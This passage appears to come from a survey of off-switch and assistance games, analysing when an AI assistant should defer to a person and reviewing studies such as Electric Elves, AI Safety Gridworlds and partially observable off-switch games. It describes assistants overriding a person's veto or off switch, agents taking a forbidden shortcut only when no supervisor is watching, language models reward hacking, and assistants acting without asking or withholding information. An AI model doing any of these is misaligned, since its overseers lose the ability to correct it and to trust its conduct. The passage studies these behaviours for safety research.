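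Benavoli and colleagues give each message in their signalling game a cost proportional to its length. Deferring adds one unit because the person has to reply. The cost of her initial comparisons doesn't affect the assistant's decision, because she has already made them when it chooses. Deferring is optimal if its expected gain is at least the expected cost of that reply, which is the same rule as for c and Δ.

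The cost of a reply is harder to determine. Comparisons show which of two options the person prefers, but they don't give utility an absolute scale. Benavoli and colleagues therefore set the cost at a fraction γ of the absolute value of the status quo. In the hotel example the status quo is worth 0, so a reply would cost nothing, whatever γ is. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome would leave Alice's preferences unchanged but raise the cost to 100γ. The model is more useful for studying the effects of a cost than for estimating its size.

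The starkest result from Benavoli and colleagues concerns an assistant that has no uncertainty. If messages carry no penalty, deferring to a rational person is as good as the assistant's own best choice. Any penalty makes deferring worse, so the assistant never defers, even to someone who is always right. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise messages to the assistant. A longer version of the work, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), gives the same advice to anyone who wants to keep a supervisory role.

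Alice is still interrupted, however, when Rob leaves the interruption out of his calculation. If replying lowers her payoff by 1 in case B and Rob ignores this, she ends up with 39.5 on average instead of 40. Losing 0.5 to keep her veto may be worthwhile if she doubts Rob's belief. Removing the penalty for messages also does little to make an assistant defer if it is already certain, because this only restores the tie, and only if the person is rational. For example, the simulated assistant that kept only a best estimate never deferred, even though messages carried no penalty.

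Some assistants may instead send too many messages. An assistant can choose its proposals by how much they would improve on the status quo, or by how likely the person is to accept them. Benavoli and colleagues call the second policy "corporate". It favours proposals that the person will probably accept even if they improve little, so reaching a good result can take many exchanges and more of the person's time. They point out that companies that charge for AI by use earn more from frequent exchanges.

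### Many rounds instead of one

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so an assistant that switches itself off gives up only one action. An assistant that handles Alice's travel for years would give up much more. Suppose Rob handles 100 trips, and for each one he can book the expensive hotel, book a guesthouse or do nothing. The hotel is worth -20 to Alice and the guesthouse 10, but Rob knows neither value. Rob proposes the hotel for the first trip, and Alice presses the off switch.

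In the one-round game, Rob would comply because it has learned that the hotel is bad. Here, 99 trips remain, and the guesthouse may be worth booking for all of them. Rob does best to skip the first trip, stay on, and propose the guesthouse for the second. So it ignores the off switch, even though Alice answered correctly, immediately and at no cost.

Alice has to use the same switch to reject a single proposal and to stop Rob altogether. A third reply, "wait", lets her block the proposal while leaving Rob on. A rational Alice says "wait" whenever Rob still has something good to propose. If she presses the off switch instead, Rob can infer that it has nothing to offer her, so it has no reason to stay on.

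This repair works only if Alice chooses the right reply. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 1% chance that she pressed the switch when she meant "wait", and that if she did, the guesthouse would be worth 10 on each of the 99 remaining trips. Staying on to check is then worth almost 10, minus the cost of one more question. The more trips remain, the less doubt Rob needs before he disregards the switch.

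Repeated play also makes Alice more likely to err, because Rob can propose whole plans with branches that depend on her later replies, and long plans are harder to judge than single actions. If her error rate rises with the length of the plan, Rob has more reason to overrule her on longer plans. A mistaken approval can also do lasting damage, because if Rob trusts her, he will draw false conclusions about what she wants and act on them later.

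One remedy is to give Alice only small, simple proposals. She could approve an easily checked plan in which Rob asks before every action, and then judge the actions one by one. But the number of answers then grows in proportion to the number of actions. Over 100 bookings like the one in case B, her vetoes would be worth 50 in total, while her answers, at 1 each, would cost 100. A household robot that asked permission to lift each cup would hardly ever do anything unwelcome, but its owner would find it too tiresome to keep. When answers are costly, the best plan is usually to ask about only some actions.

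These failures may be mild. After Alice refuses the hotel, Rob skips a turn and asks about something else rather than booking it anyway. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure may still stop if she tells it to. Corrigibility could therefore be a matter of degree. An assistant that falls short of the strict definition might still avoid the worst outcomes, but nobody has yet worked out how far short it can safely fall.

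This reassurance holds only as long as Rob believes what Alice tells it. In case B, an error rate of 2% was enough for Rob to book after a "no". If Rob takes an irreversible action without asking, Alice's later "stop" is of no use.

### The cost of waiting

A late answer can be expensive even if Alice doesn't mind giving it. Suppose the booking loses 5% of its remaining value for every hour that Rob waits, so that after t hours it is worth 0.95ᵗ × U. A good booking stays good and a bad one stays bad, so Alice's answer doesn't change, and a refused booking is still worth 0. In case A, deferring is then worth 18 × 0.95ᵗ, and it beats booking at once as long as

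t < ln(18/10) / ln(1/0.95) = 0.588/0.0513 ≈ 11.5 hours

In case A, Rob can wait overnight for Alice to decide, but in case B the limit is ln(40.5/40) / ln(1/0.95), or about 0.24 hours, which is just under 15 minutes.

Rob will seldom know in advance how long she will take to reply. Suppose her reply is equally likely to come at any moment, with an average delay of m hours. Averaging 0.95ᵗ over the possible delays gives 1/(1 + 0.0513m). Deferring is then worthwhile up to an average delay of 15.6 hours in case A and still a little under 15 minutes in case B. The limit in case A is higher than before because a reply that comes sooner than average saves more value than an equally late one loses.

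Under these assumptions, if Rob was right to start waiting, he never has a reason to give up before Alice replies. Each hour reduces the value of waiting and the value of booking by the same proportion, and Alice is as likely to reply in the next hour as she was in the first.

A delay matters less if the assistant has something else to do in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares two tasks in which an agent lacks a requirement that it can look for in the records or get from a person. The tasks are the same except that one also has a unit of work left that doesn't depend on the requirement. The agent turns to the person sooner when it has this extra work, because it can do the work while waiting for an answer but not while searching. For example, a purchasing agent that needs to know a delivery time should ask the manager immediately if it still has costs to calculate,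 but search earlier orders first if it has nothing else to do. Busy agents may therefore ask people more questions than idle ones, which adds to the queue for anyone who supervises several of them.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Engineers faced this trade-off long before the off-switch game. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. For each message a user opened, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then either opened the calendar and filled in the details, asked the user first, or did nothing.

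Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 - p) × u(act, unwanted)

Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option at a given p is the one with the highest line there. The following example uses invented utilities.

| LookOut's choice | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
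|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 - 0.8p. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 25%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating hard and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only if p is between 50% and 60%. If a question is worth less than about 0.56, LookOut should never ask, and should act only if p is above about 56%. This is another form of the cost threshold in the hotel example.

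Horvitz let users set the utilities or choose the two probability thresholds directly. He also found that people wanted time to read a message before LookOut offered to help, and more time for longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut timed its offers to match. If a user didn't respond to a question, LookOut's animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on p, and LookOut extended it if it detected the user saying "hmm".

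### The Electric Elves

In LookOut's calculation, the value of asking doesn't depend on how long the answer takes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that leaving out the delay becomes a problem when other people are waiting for the decision. They learned this from the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each assistant, called Friday, represented one researcher and could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

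The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to hand over the decision. After handing one over, it waited as long as the user took to answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This led to new failures. When one user didn't respond in time, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. In a fourth error, Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

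Scerri and colleagues responded with "transfer-of-control strategies", which are planned sequences of handing a decision over, taking it back and buying time. In the simplest of these, the user has control until time T, and then the assistant decides. Its expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) - W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) - W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the assistant, and W(t) is the cost of having no decision until time t. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where the assistant must take over. Longer strategies add a term for each further step. For example, after the assistant postpones a meeting, W grows more slowly, but the postponement adds a cost of its own.

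On average, users took five minutes to respond at their workstations and an hour when the assistant, Friday, reached them on a handheld computer. They took about two days to decide whether to give a research presentation. Scerri and colleagues modelled these delays with an exponential distribution, under which the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long Friday has waited.

If the two decision qualities are constant, differentiating the formula with respect to T shows that the assistant should take over when the cost of waiting another minute exceeds the chance of a reply in that minute multiplied by the advantage of the user's decision over its own. Suppose that advantage is 10 and the total cost of waiting t minutes is 0.1t², so another minute costs about 0.2t. If a user at a workstation has about a one in five chance of replying each minute, the assistant should wait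 10 minutes. If a user with a handheld has a one in sixty chance, it should wait only 50 seconds. The assistant should therefore wait less time for users who are likely to take longer to reply.

The rule also explains why a fixed time limit worked badly, since the right limit depends on where the user is and how much is at stake. Scerri and colleagues prove that if the harm from waiting grows steadily instead of accelerating, no time limit is right, because the assistant should either decide immediately or leave the decision with the user indefinitely.

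Postponing to give the user more time helps most when the user's chance of replying is moderate. Someone who rarely replies probably won't use the extra time, and someone who replies quickly doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues show that no single strategy is best in every situation, and that any number of postponements can be optimal under some conditions.

The following expected utilities come from their model, with parameters they chose to fit the Electric Elves. The user participates actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

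| Meeting and user's location | Assistant decides at once | User decides, however late | User first, then assistant | The same with a postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | -277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | -6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | -7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | -2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

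Unlimited deference has disastrous results in every row. The numbers are so large largely because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, and no late meeting does that much harm. The comparison between the other columns is more informative. Giving the user a first chance nearly triples the value of the decision in the top row but adds nothing in the bottom row, where a reply is unlikely to come before the penalty for waiting grows too large.

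For daily use, Scerri and colleagues built these considerations into a planning model that computed the best action for each of 2,800 possible situations in a meeting. The model gave a larger penalty to contacting a user by phone than at a workstation, and it ruled out a fourth postponement. It treated every reply as correct, so it accounted for slow replies but did not address user mistakes.

Ten researchers used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the Friday agent usually made at least half of these changes on its own. The system also chose the presenter for five of seven research meetings, and a person chose the other two. None of the earlier catastrophic errors recurred after the new version was introduced. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as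 handing over a decision a few minutes too early.

These results show that the system was usable but are weaker evidence that its decisions were good. Scerri and colleagues had no comparison group, some of them used the system themselves, and they acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to show whether a decision was optimal.

They also varied the model's parameters to see when the assistant would consult the user. It did so in the most situations when the penalty for rescheduling a meeting was moderate. If the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, and if it was very high, the assistant could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. In both cases the user's answer was unlikely to change the decision. As the user's average response time increased, the assistant consulted the user in fewer situations, with a fairly sudden drop at a point that depended on the penalty for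 asking.

Scerri and colleagues tested whether the need for such strategies was specific to their office by generating random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting costs rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most competent member and leave it there. When they rose fast, it was usually to give that member a brief chance and then take the decision back.

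Some users also started coming to meetings a minute or two early so that their assistant, Friday, would not count them as late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had lost privacy because the system posted their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, returned to privacy and office social norms.

Users sometimes wanted to keep a decision whatever the calculation recommended, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions in particular situations. For example, a user could stop Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning model put these prohibitions ahead of expected utility, so Friday had to leave the decision to the user even when it calculated that waiting would do more harm than the user's answer would do good.

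## What changes when the human may not answer at all?

In the cases so far, Alice has always replied eventually. But she may be on a long flight or miss the message, and Rob then needs a rule for what happens to the booking. The calculation below adds a column for silence to the payoff table of the off-switch game. It is a simple extension of the hotel cases and does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

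### Three defaults on silence

Suppose Alice answers correctly with probability r, the response probability, and otherwise stays silent. For now, assume she is equally likely to answer about a good hotel or a bad one. The value of deferring then depends on the default on silence, which is what happens to the proposed booking if she doesn't answer. Rob may have to drop the booking, it may go ahead, or Rob may get to decide.

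When Alice answers, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], as it is with an ideal person. That is 18 in case A and 40.5 in case B. When she doesn't answer, dropping the booking is worth 0, a booking that goes ahead is worth E[U], and letting Rob choose is worth the larger of the two.

| Default on silence | Value of deferring | Case A, r = 50% | Case B, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob drops the booking | r × E[max(U, 0)] | 9 | 20.25 |
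| The booking goes ahead | r × E[max(U, 0)] + (1 - r) × E[U] | 14 | 40.25 |
| The choice returns to Rob | r × E[max(U, 0)] + (1 - r) × max(E[U], 0) | 14 | 40.25 |
| For comparison: Rob books at once | | 10 | 40 |

If silence stops the booking, deferring is better only when r × E[max(U, 0)] is greater than max(E[U], 0), where r is the chance that Alice answers. In case A, r has to exceed 10/18, or about 56%. In case B, it has to exceed 40/40.5, or about 99%, so the AI does better to book without deferring to Alice even if she is never wrong and misses only one message in fifty.

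Under the other two defaults, the incentive to defer is r times the ideal Δ, which is 8r in case A and 0.5r in case B. If asking and waiting are free, Rob never loses by proposing a booking that looks good. The two defaults differ only for bookings that look bad. Suppose Rob's belief about a booking's utility is uniform between -60 and 40, so the expected utility is -10. If Rob gets the choice back, it drops the booking and has lost nothing by asking. If silence lets the booking go ahead, deferring is worth 8r - 10(1 - r), so Rob does better to drop the booking without asking unless r is above 56%. When the default matches what Rob would have done alone, deferring never leaves Rob worse off than acting alone.

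Dropping the booking when the human doesn't answer adds only wrong vetoes, which are the worse error when the assistant is confident. Letting the booking go ahead adds only wrong approvals. Case B is therefore very sensitive to which default is used.

Stopping the booking when Alice is silent can leave her worse off than letting it go ahead. This stricter default ensures that no hotel is booked without her approval only if Rob asks, and the off-switch game lets Rob act without asking. In case A with r at 50%, Rob does so, and 40% of the time Alice ends up with a hotel she didn't want. If silence lets the booking go ahead, Rob proposes it first, Alice stops half of the bad ones, and the figure drops to 20%. The stricter default therefore protects an absent person only if something other than Rob's calculation keeps Rob from acting without asking.

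The lenient defaults, by contrast, give Rob a reason to propose the booking even when r is 1%, but 99% of the bad bookings then go through. If nobody ever answers, proposing a booking has the same result as making it immediately, even though Rob has formally deferred every time. A record of how often an assistant submits its plans for approval is therefore weak evidence of oversight unless it also includes how often someone replied.

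The error rate that Rob can accept from Alice also depends on what happens when she doesn't answer. In case A, with an r of 86%, the limit falls from 31% to about 25% if silence stops the booking. If silence returns the choice to Rob, the limit stays at 31%, because a lower r reduces the benefit of Alice's right answers and the harm of her wrong ones in the same proportion.

### Deadlines

The probability that Alice responds depends on how long Rob can wait. Suppose her response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 minutes, and the hotel keeps its offer open for an hour. She then answers in time with probability 1 - exp(-60/30), or about 86%. If Rob doesn't book unless she answers, deferring is worth 15.6 in case A, which is enough to justify waiting, and 35 in case B, which isn't. Even if the booking loses no value while Rob waits, deferring is justified only when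 the deadline is at least 24 minutes away in case A, or about 2 hours and 12 minutes away in case B.

These figures assume that Alice is reachable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she is on a flight and can't answer before the offer ends. Then r can't exceed 90% for any deadline before she lands, so Rob will not defer in case B.

Her silence is also evidence that she is on the flight. After an hour without a reply, the probability of that has risen from 10% to about 45%, so a reply in the next minute has become much less likely. Unlike an assistant that expects only exponential delays, one that allows for absence can be right to wait at first and stop later.

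### When silence is evidence about the action

People often reply only when they object. Suppose that in case B Alice answers 90% of proposals for bad hotels but only 30% of proposals for good ones. A bad hotel followed by silence has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a good one followed by silence has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Her silence therefore lowers the chance that the hotel is bad from 10% to 0.01/0.64, or about 1.6%.

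With such a person, letting the booking go ahead if she doesn't answer works well. Deferring is worth 40.45, or 90% of the ideal incentive, although she answers only 36% of messages. The gain over booking at once is the expected harm from bad hotels multiplied by her response rate for bad hotels. Her response rate for good ones doesn't affect it. If silence stopped the booking, deferring to the same person would be worth only 12.15, because Rob would drop most of the hotels she would have liked.

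The inference fails if Alice is away. Silence is then equally likely for good and bad hotels, so the chance of a bad one is still 10%, whatever Rob has concluded. The mistake is more serious in case A, where Rob would use the same response rates to lower its estimate from 40% to about 9%. Reminders can add to the error. If Rob sends one in case B and counts a second silence as independent evidence, its estimate drops to 0.2%, even though one long flight explains both silences.

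Rob can correct for this by including Alice's possible absence in its model. With a 20% chance that Alice is away, the first silence in case B lowers the risk to 3.9% instead of 1.6%. A read receipt would help distinguish silent consent from an unseen message, though it wouldn't show how carefully she had looked.

### Robots that plan around absent people

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models a robot that moves through a building without being sure where it is, and can ask people in their offices. Each person has an availability, which is the probability of giving any answer before the robot stops waiting, and an accuracy, which is the probability that an answer is right. Availability corresponds to r, except that these people may also give wrong answers. If no answer comes, the robot itself chooses the best action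 that doesn't involve asking. People report where the robot is but don't tell it what to do, so this is a model of asking rather than deferring.

Rosenthal and colleagues penalize the robot for a question only if the person answers, because they assume that an ignored request bothers nobody. In the hotel example, if the choice returns to Rob when there is no reply, this makes the incentive r × (Δ - c), where c is the penalty for an answer. Rob should then ask whenever Δ is greater than c, however unlikely a reply is. A penalty for every message, answered or not, is a better model for someone who lands after a long flight to find 200 notifications. The incentive is then rΔ - c, and with a penalty of 1 in case A, Rob should ask only if r is above 12.5%.

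A robot rarely knows people's availability in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues simulated one that started by assuming that neither of two people would ever answer. When it always followed the plan that currently looked best, it learned very slowly, because its assumption gave it no reason to ask. Their own algorithm sometimes acts at random, and it estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%, close to the true 70% and 40%. This exploration lowered its average reward to 3.0, compared with 4.7 for the robot that didn't explore and 5.6 for one that knew the true values from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their algorithm, because the robot that didn't explore earned very little when it happened to start with the route past the less available person.

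Learning from silence is also difficult because a robot that isn't sure where it is can't be sure who failed to answer. It may attribute the absence of someone who never answers to a person who always does. With availability data from a real building, the model produced a longer route that passed more people likely to be in.

Availability also depends on how the robot asks. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that kept a running estimate of how likely a person was to help. After two consecutive refusals, the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. If the robot had given up after the refusals, it would have wrongly concluded that the person was unhelpful, when the problem was its poor explanation.

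In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) address when a robot should stop waiting for help and look for someone else. Their robot, CoBot, travels around a university building but has no arms, so it needs someone to press the lift buttons. It waits at the lift for a while and then fetches a person from an office. When they modelled arrivals at the lift as a Poisson process, in which someone is equally likely to turn up at any moment, the robot never stopped waiting.

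They therefore borrowed a rule from the ski rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis until the rental fees add up to the purchase price, and then buy a pair. The skier never spends more than twice what the best choice in hindsight would have cost. Likewise, if fetching somebody is expected to take CoBot three minutes, it can wait three minutes and then go, which limits the expected total to six minutes. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely anyone is to come.

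In simulations of two floors, people used the lift every 5 minutes on average on the busier floor and every 10 minutes on the quieter one. A robot that went straight to an office almost always found help in under three minutes. Waiting at the lift first took longer, but it cut office visits by half on the busier floor and by 20% on the quieter one.

People may stay more willing to help if a robot visits them less often. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people, and 69% would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift. Only 47% would do so if they had left their office and found someone else already there. Needless requests can therefore make people less likely to respond to later ones. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that a robot that asks too often annoys people, but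 one that asks too rarely may fail at its task.

An assistant that estimates r during its first weeks may also overestimate how readily people will help later. On CoBot's first 66 trips between floors, help came after one minute on average, because people were curious about the robot. After the novelty wore off, CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone.

### Using the wait

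An assistant can do useful work while the person is away. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is out. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough first and asks about the filling when she comes home. If she will be back too late for that, it bakes an apple pie, the one it thinks she is most likely to enjoy.

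The robot's plan depends on feedback it doesn't have yet. Shah and colleagues contrast this with systems that finish learning a person's preferences before acting on them. Such a system can't make the dough before asking, whereas a robot in an assistance game can act, learn and act again.

Making dough is safe because it is useful whatever she answers, and other preparatory work is safe because the assistant can undo it. If the hotel offers free cancellation, Rob can book the room now and let Alice cancel later. She then has until the cancellation deadline to decide, rather than just the hour for which the offer is open. That deadline may be days away, well after her flight has landed.

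A cancellation fee makes the booking partly irreversible. Suppose the fee lowers Alice's utility by f, and she is certain to see the booking before the cancellation deadline. She cancels only if keeping the room would be worse than paying the fee. In case A, booking first is then worth

10 + (40 - f)²/200

for fees of up to 40. With no fee this is 18, the same as with an ideal Alice who answers at once. With a fee of 10 it is 14.5, and with a fee of 40 it is 10, because she can no longer gain anything by cancelling. Waiting for her answer was worth 15.6 with the one-hour deadline if silence stopped the booking. Compared with that, Rob should book first if the fee is below about 6.6 and wait if it is higher. For an action that nobody can undo, her answer is useful only if it comes beforehand.

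Doing nothing can also be irreversible. The 56% and 99% limits assume that Rob loses the opportunity if Alice doesn't answer his proposal. If the room stays available, Rob can ask again every day, and Alice has an independent 50% chance of replying each day, then the probability that she replies within a week is 99.2%. That is high enough for Rob to defer even in case B, as long as the delay does no harm. Dropping an action when the human doesn't reply is therefore a much more severe default when the offer expires than when it stays open.

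Agents don't automatically avoid irreversible actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box aside, which takes longer but leaves it movable, or push it into a corner, where it stays for good. Two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, ignored this difference because their reward favoured the shorter route and they had no later feedback to plan for. Leike and colleagues suggest discouraging irreversible actions directly. They also warn against measuring an agent's side effects by comparison with doing nothing, because doing nothing may itself have bad results.

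### Agents that can tell when nobody is watching

In another of these environments, the absent supervisor, the agent's reward depends on whether a supervisor is present. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts 1. The long path takes nine steps and earns 41. The shortcut takes three steps and earns 47, but it crosses a tile that the designers want the agent to avoid. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is present. A hidden performance score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present, so the shortcut always scores 17 on it.

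A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, because nothing in the reward indicates that the tile matters when nobody is watching. Rob's payoff, by contrast, is Alice's utility whether or not she is there, and her absence deprives it only of information. An assistant that treated the penalties as evidence of what the supervisor wants would have reason to avoid the tile in every episode.

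The problem also depends on the agent knowing when it is alone. If it couldn't tell, the shortcut would be worth 32 on average, less than the long path. The penalty would deter the agent as long as the supervisor were present more than 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 30 equals the 6 points that the shortcut saves. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

*Parenting*, a 2019 method, trains an agent on human feedback and gives no signal for actions that nobody sees. After 50 queries with a supervisor present, the agent's policy stayed optimal in 96 of 100 trials when the supervisor was removed, and in the other four the agent ran into a wall. This was an easier test than the original because the agent had never learned that the shortcut earns more reward when nobody is watching.

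Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later gave four language models a text version of the same grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. All four usually took the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. An agent that always takes the shortcut would get 32 and 17, so these models seem to have overlooked the supervisor rather than exploited the supervisor's absence.

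Training may change that. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, and before the run ended the largest scored about 40 on that reward and about 25 on the hidden score. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised would score 44 and 29. The model came close to both, which suggests it had learned to avoid the shortcut in most supervised episodes and take it in nearly all unsupervised ones.

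*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave models a warning whenever they did something the hidden score penalised, even when the supervisor was away. The models used the warnings to write rules for themselves between rounds. Gemini 3 Flash then took the long path in all three trials, but its median result was the same without warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from a median hidden score of 17 to 25, with results between 17 and 41. In a separate test, accurate warnings led Claude Sonnet to the long path, but false alarms on 20% of harmless steps brought it back to the shortcut. The method needs a monitor that keeps working when the supervisor is away, so it doesn't test how an agent behaves without supervision.

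## What changes when the human knows less than the assistant or can be misled?

Suppose now that Alice answers every message at once, makes no reasoning mistakes and doesn't mind the interruption. She may still give Rob the wrong answer, because the value of a hotel depends on facts as well as tastes, and Rob may have read about the building site next door while Alice hasn't. Researchers call this partial observability, which means that a player sees only part of what affects the outcome. A missing fact can push every answer in the same direction, as a lasting bias can but random error does not.

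### The partially observable off-switch game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues keep the three moves of the original game but add a hidden state of the world that determines the payoff. Each player gets an observation of that state and chooses based on it. The two players still share one payoff, both are rational and know the rules, and asking the person carries no penalty.

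Their main example concerns a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"). All four combinations are equally likely. She sees only the version and the assistant sees only the type of code. Leaving the code unused is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

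| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose the assistant always proposes the code and waits. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of (3 - 5)/2 = -1 from running it, so she stops it. With version 2.0 the average is (-1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The code therefore runs in two of the four cases, and the expected payoff is (-1 + 5)/4 = 1.

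Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and proposes only modern code. The person still stops proposed code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The code now runs in three cases, and the expected payoff is (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies does better. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she used to veto although it would have worked. Legacy code that fails on version 2.0 adds no new loss, because she would have allowed it anyway.

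So a rational assistant with exactly the person's goals bypasses a rational person half the time. She is still quite useful to it, because alone it could get a payoff of only 1/2, by running legacy code and taking any action with modern code. If either player could see both facts, the payoff would be 2.

### Who should decide when knowledge is divided

The original theorem holds in a more general form. A player's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation contains. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observation is redundant, and that never deferring is optimal if the person's is redundant. Neither player has to know everything. Rob can leave the decision to Alice even if there is much she doesn't know about the hotel, as long as he knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.

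The proof compares the real assistant with a hypothetical one that sees exactly what the person sees. The hypothetical pair does no worse if the assistant leaves every decision to her, because she can do whatever the two of them would have done together. The real assistant sees less, so the real pair cannot do better than the hypothetical pair, and they do equally well if the real assistant always defers.

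One might expect everything between these extremes to be orderly, with more deference the more the person knows. It isn't. In a variant of the file example there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always defers to her. She stops the code on any version 1 and allows it on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and proposes only code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The full number lets her stop code B on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination, and allow it on version 1.1. That rule would be wrong for code A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1, so the assistant doesn't ask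 her about code A.

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the work, gives an example of the reverse, in which an assistant with less information defers less. A bug-fixing program that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs in a codebase consults the programmer unless there are many. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it consults her only when there are few, and the expected payoff drops from 11/6 to 5/3.

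Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably make it defer more either, unless it can report everything it observes. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant has three possible observations. With no way to send messages, it always defers, for a payoff of 7.5. With a choice of two messages, it tells the person which of two observations it has made and acts alone on the third, which raises the payoff to 9.75. They can make the third observation as common as they like, so allowing two messages can take the assistant from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. With three messages, it can report any of the observations and can again defer every time.

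These are constructed cases, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar ones arise in practice. But the cases show that how often an assistant defers is a poor measure of how well it serves someone, because in all of them the better-informed pair gets the higher payoff, whether the assistant asks more or less. Garber and colleagues also explain why an assistant that avoids its off switch to achieve a higher payoff might still be a concern. The payoff in the model may capture only part of what the person cares about, so an assistant that maximises it by going around her may neglect the rest.

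The guarantee in this result that information never lowers the payoff holds only if the person takes the assistant's behaviour into account. A simpler person ignores that the assistant has chosen to ask and judges only from her own observation. In one example, such a person gets a payoff of 1/3 when she sees the situation in detail and 1/2 when she sees it only roughly, because the rough view makes her approve a class of proposals that the assistant can then filter. An assistant acting in her interests would therefore have a reason to withhold the details from her.

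### Hiding things for the person's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask when an assistant that shares the person's payoff would interfere with her observations. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but left her better informed. They find three reasons why an ideal assistant should sometimes interfere, although Good's theorem might suggest that it never would.

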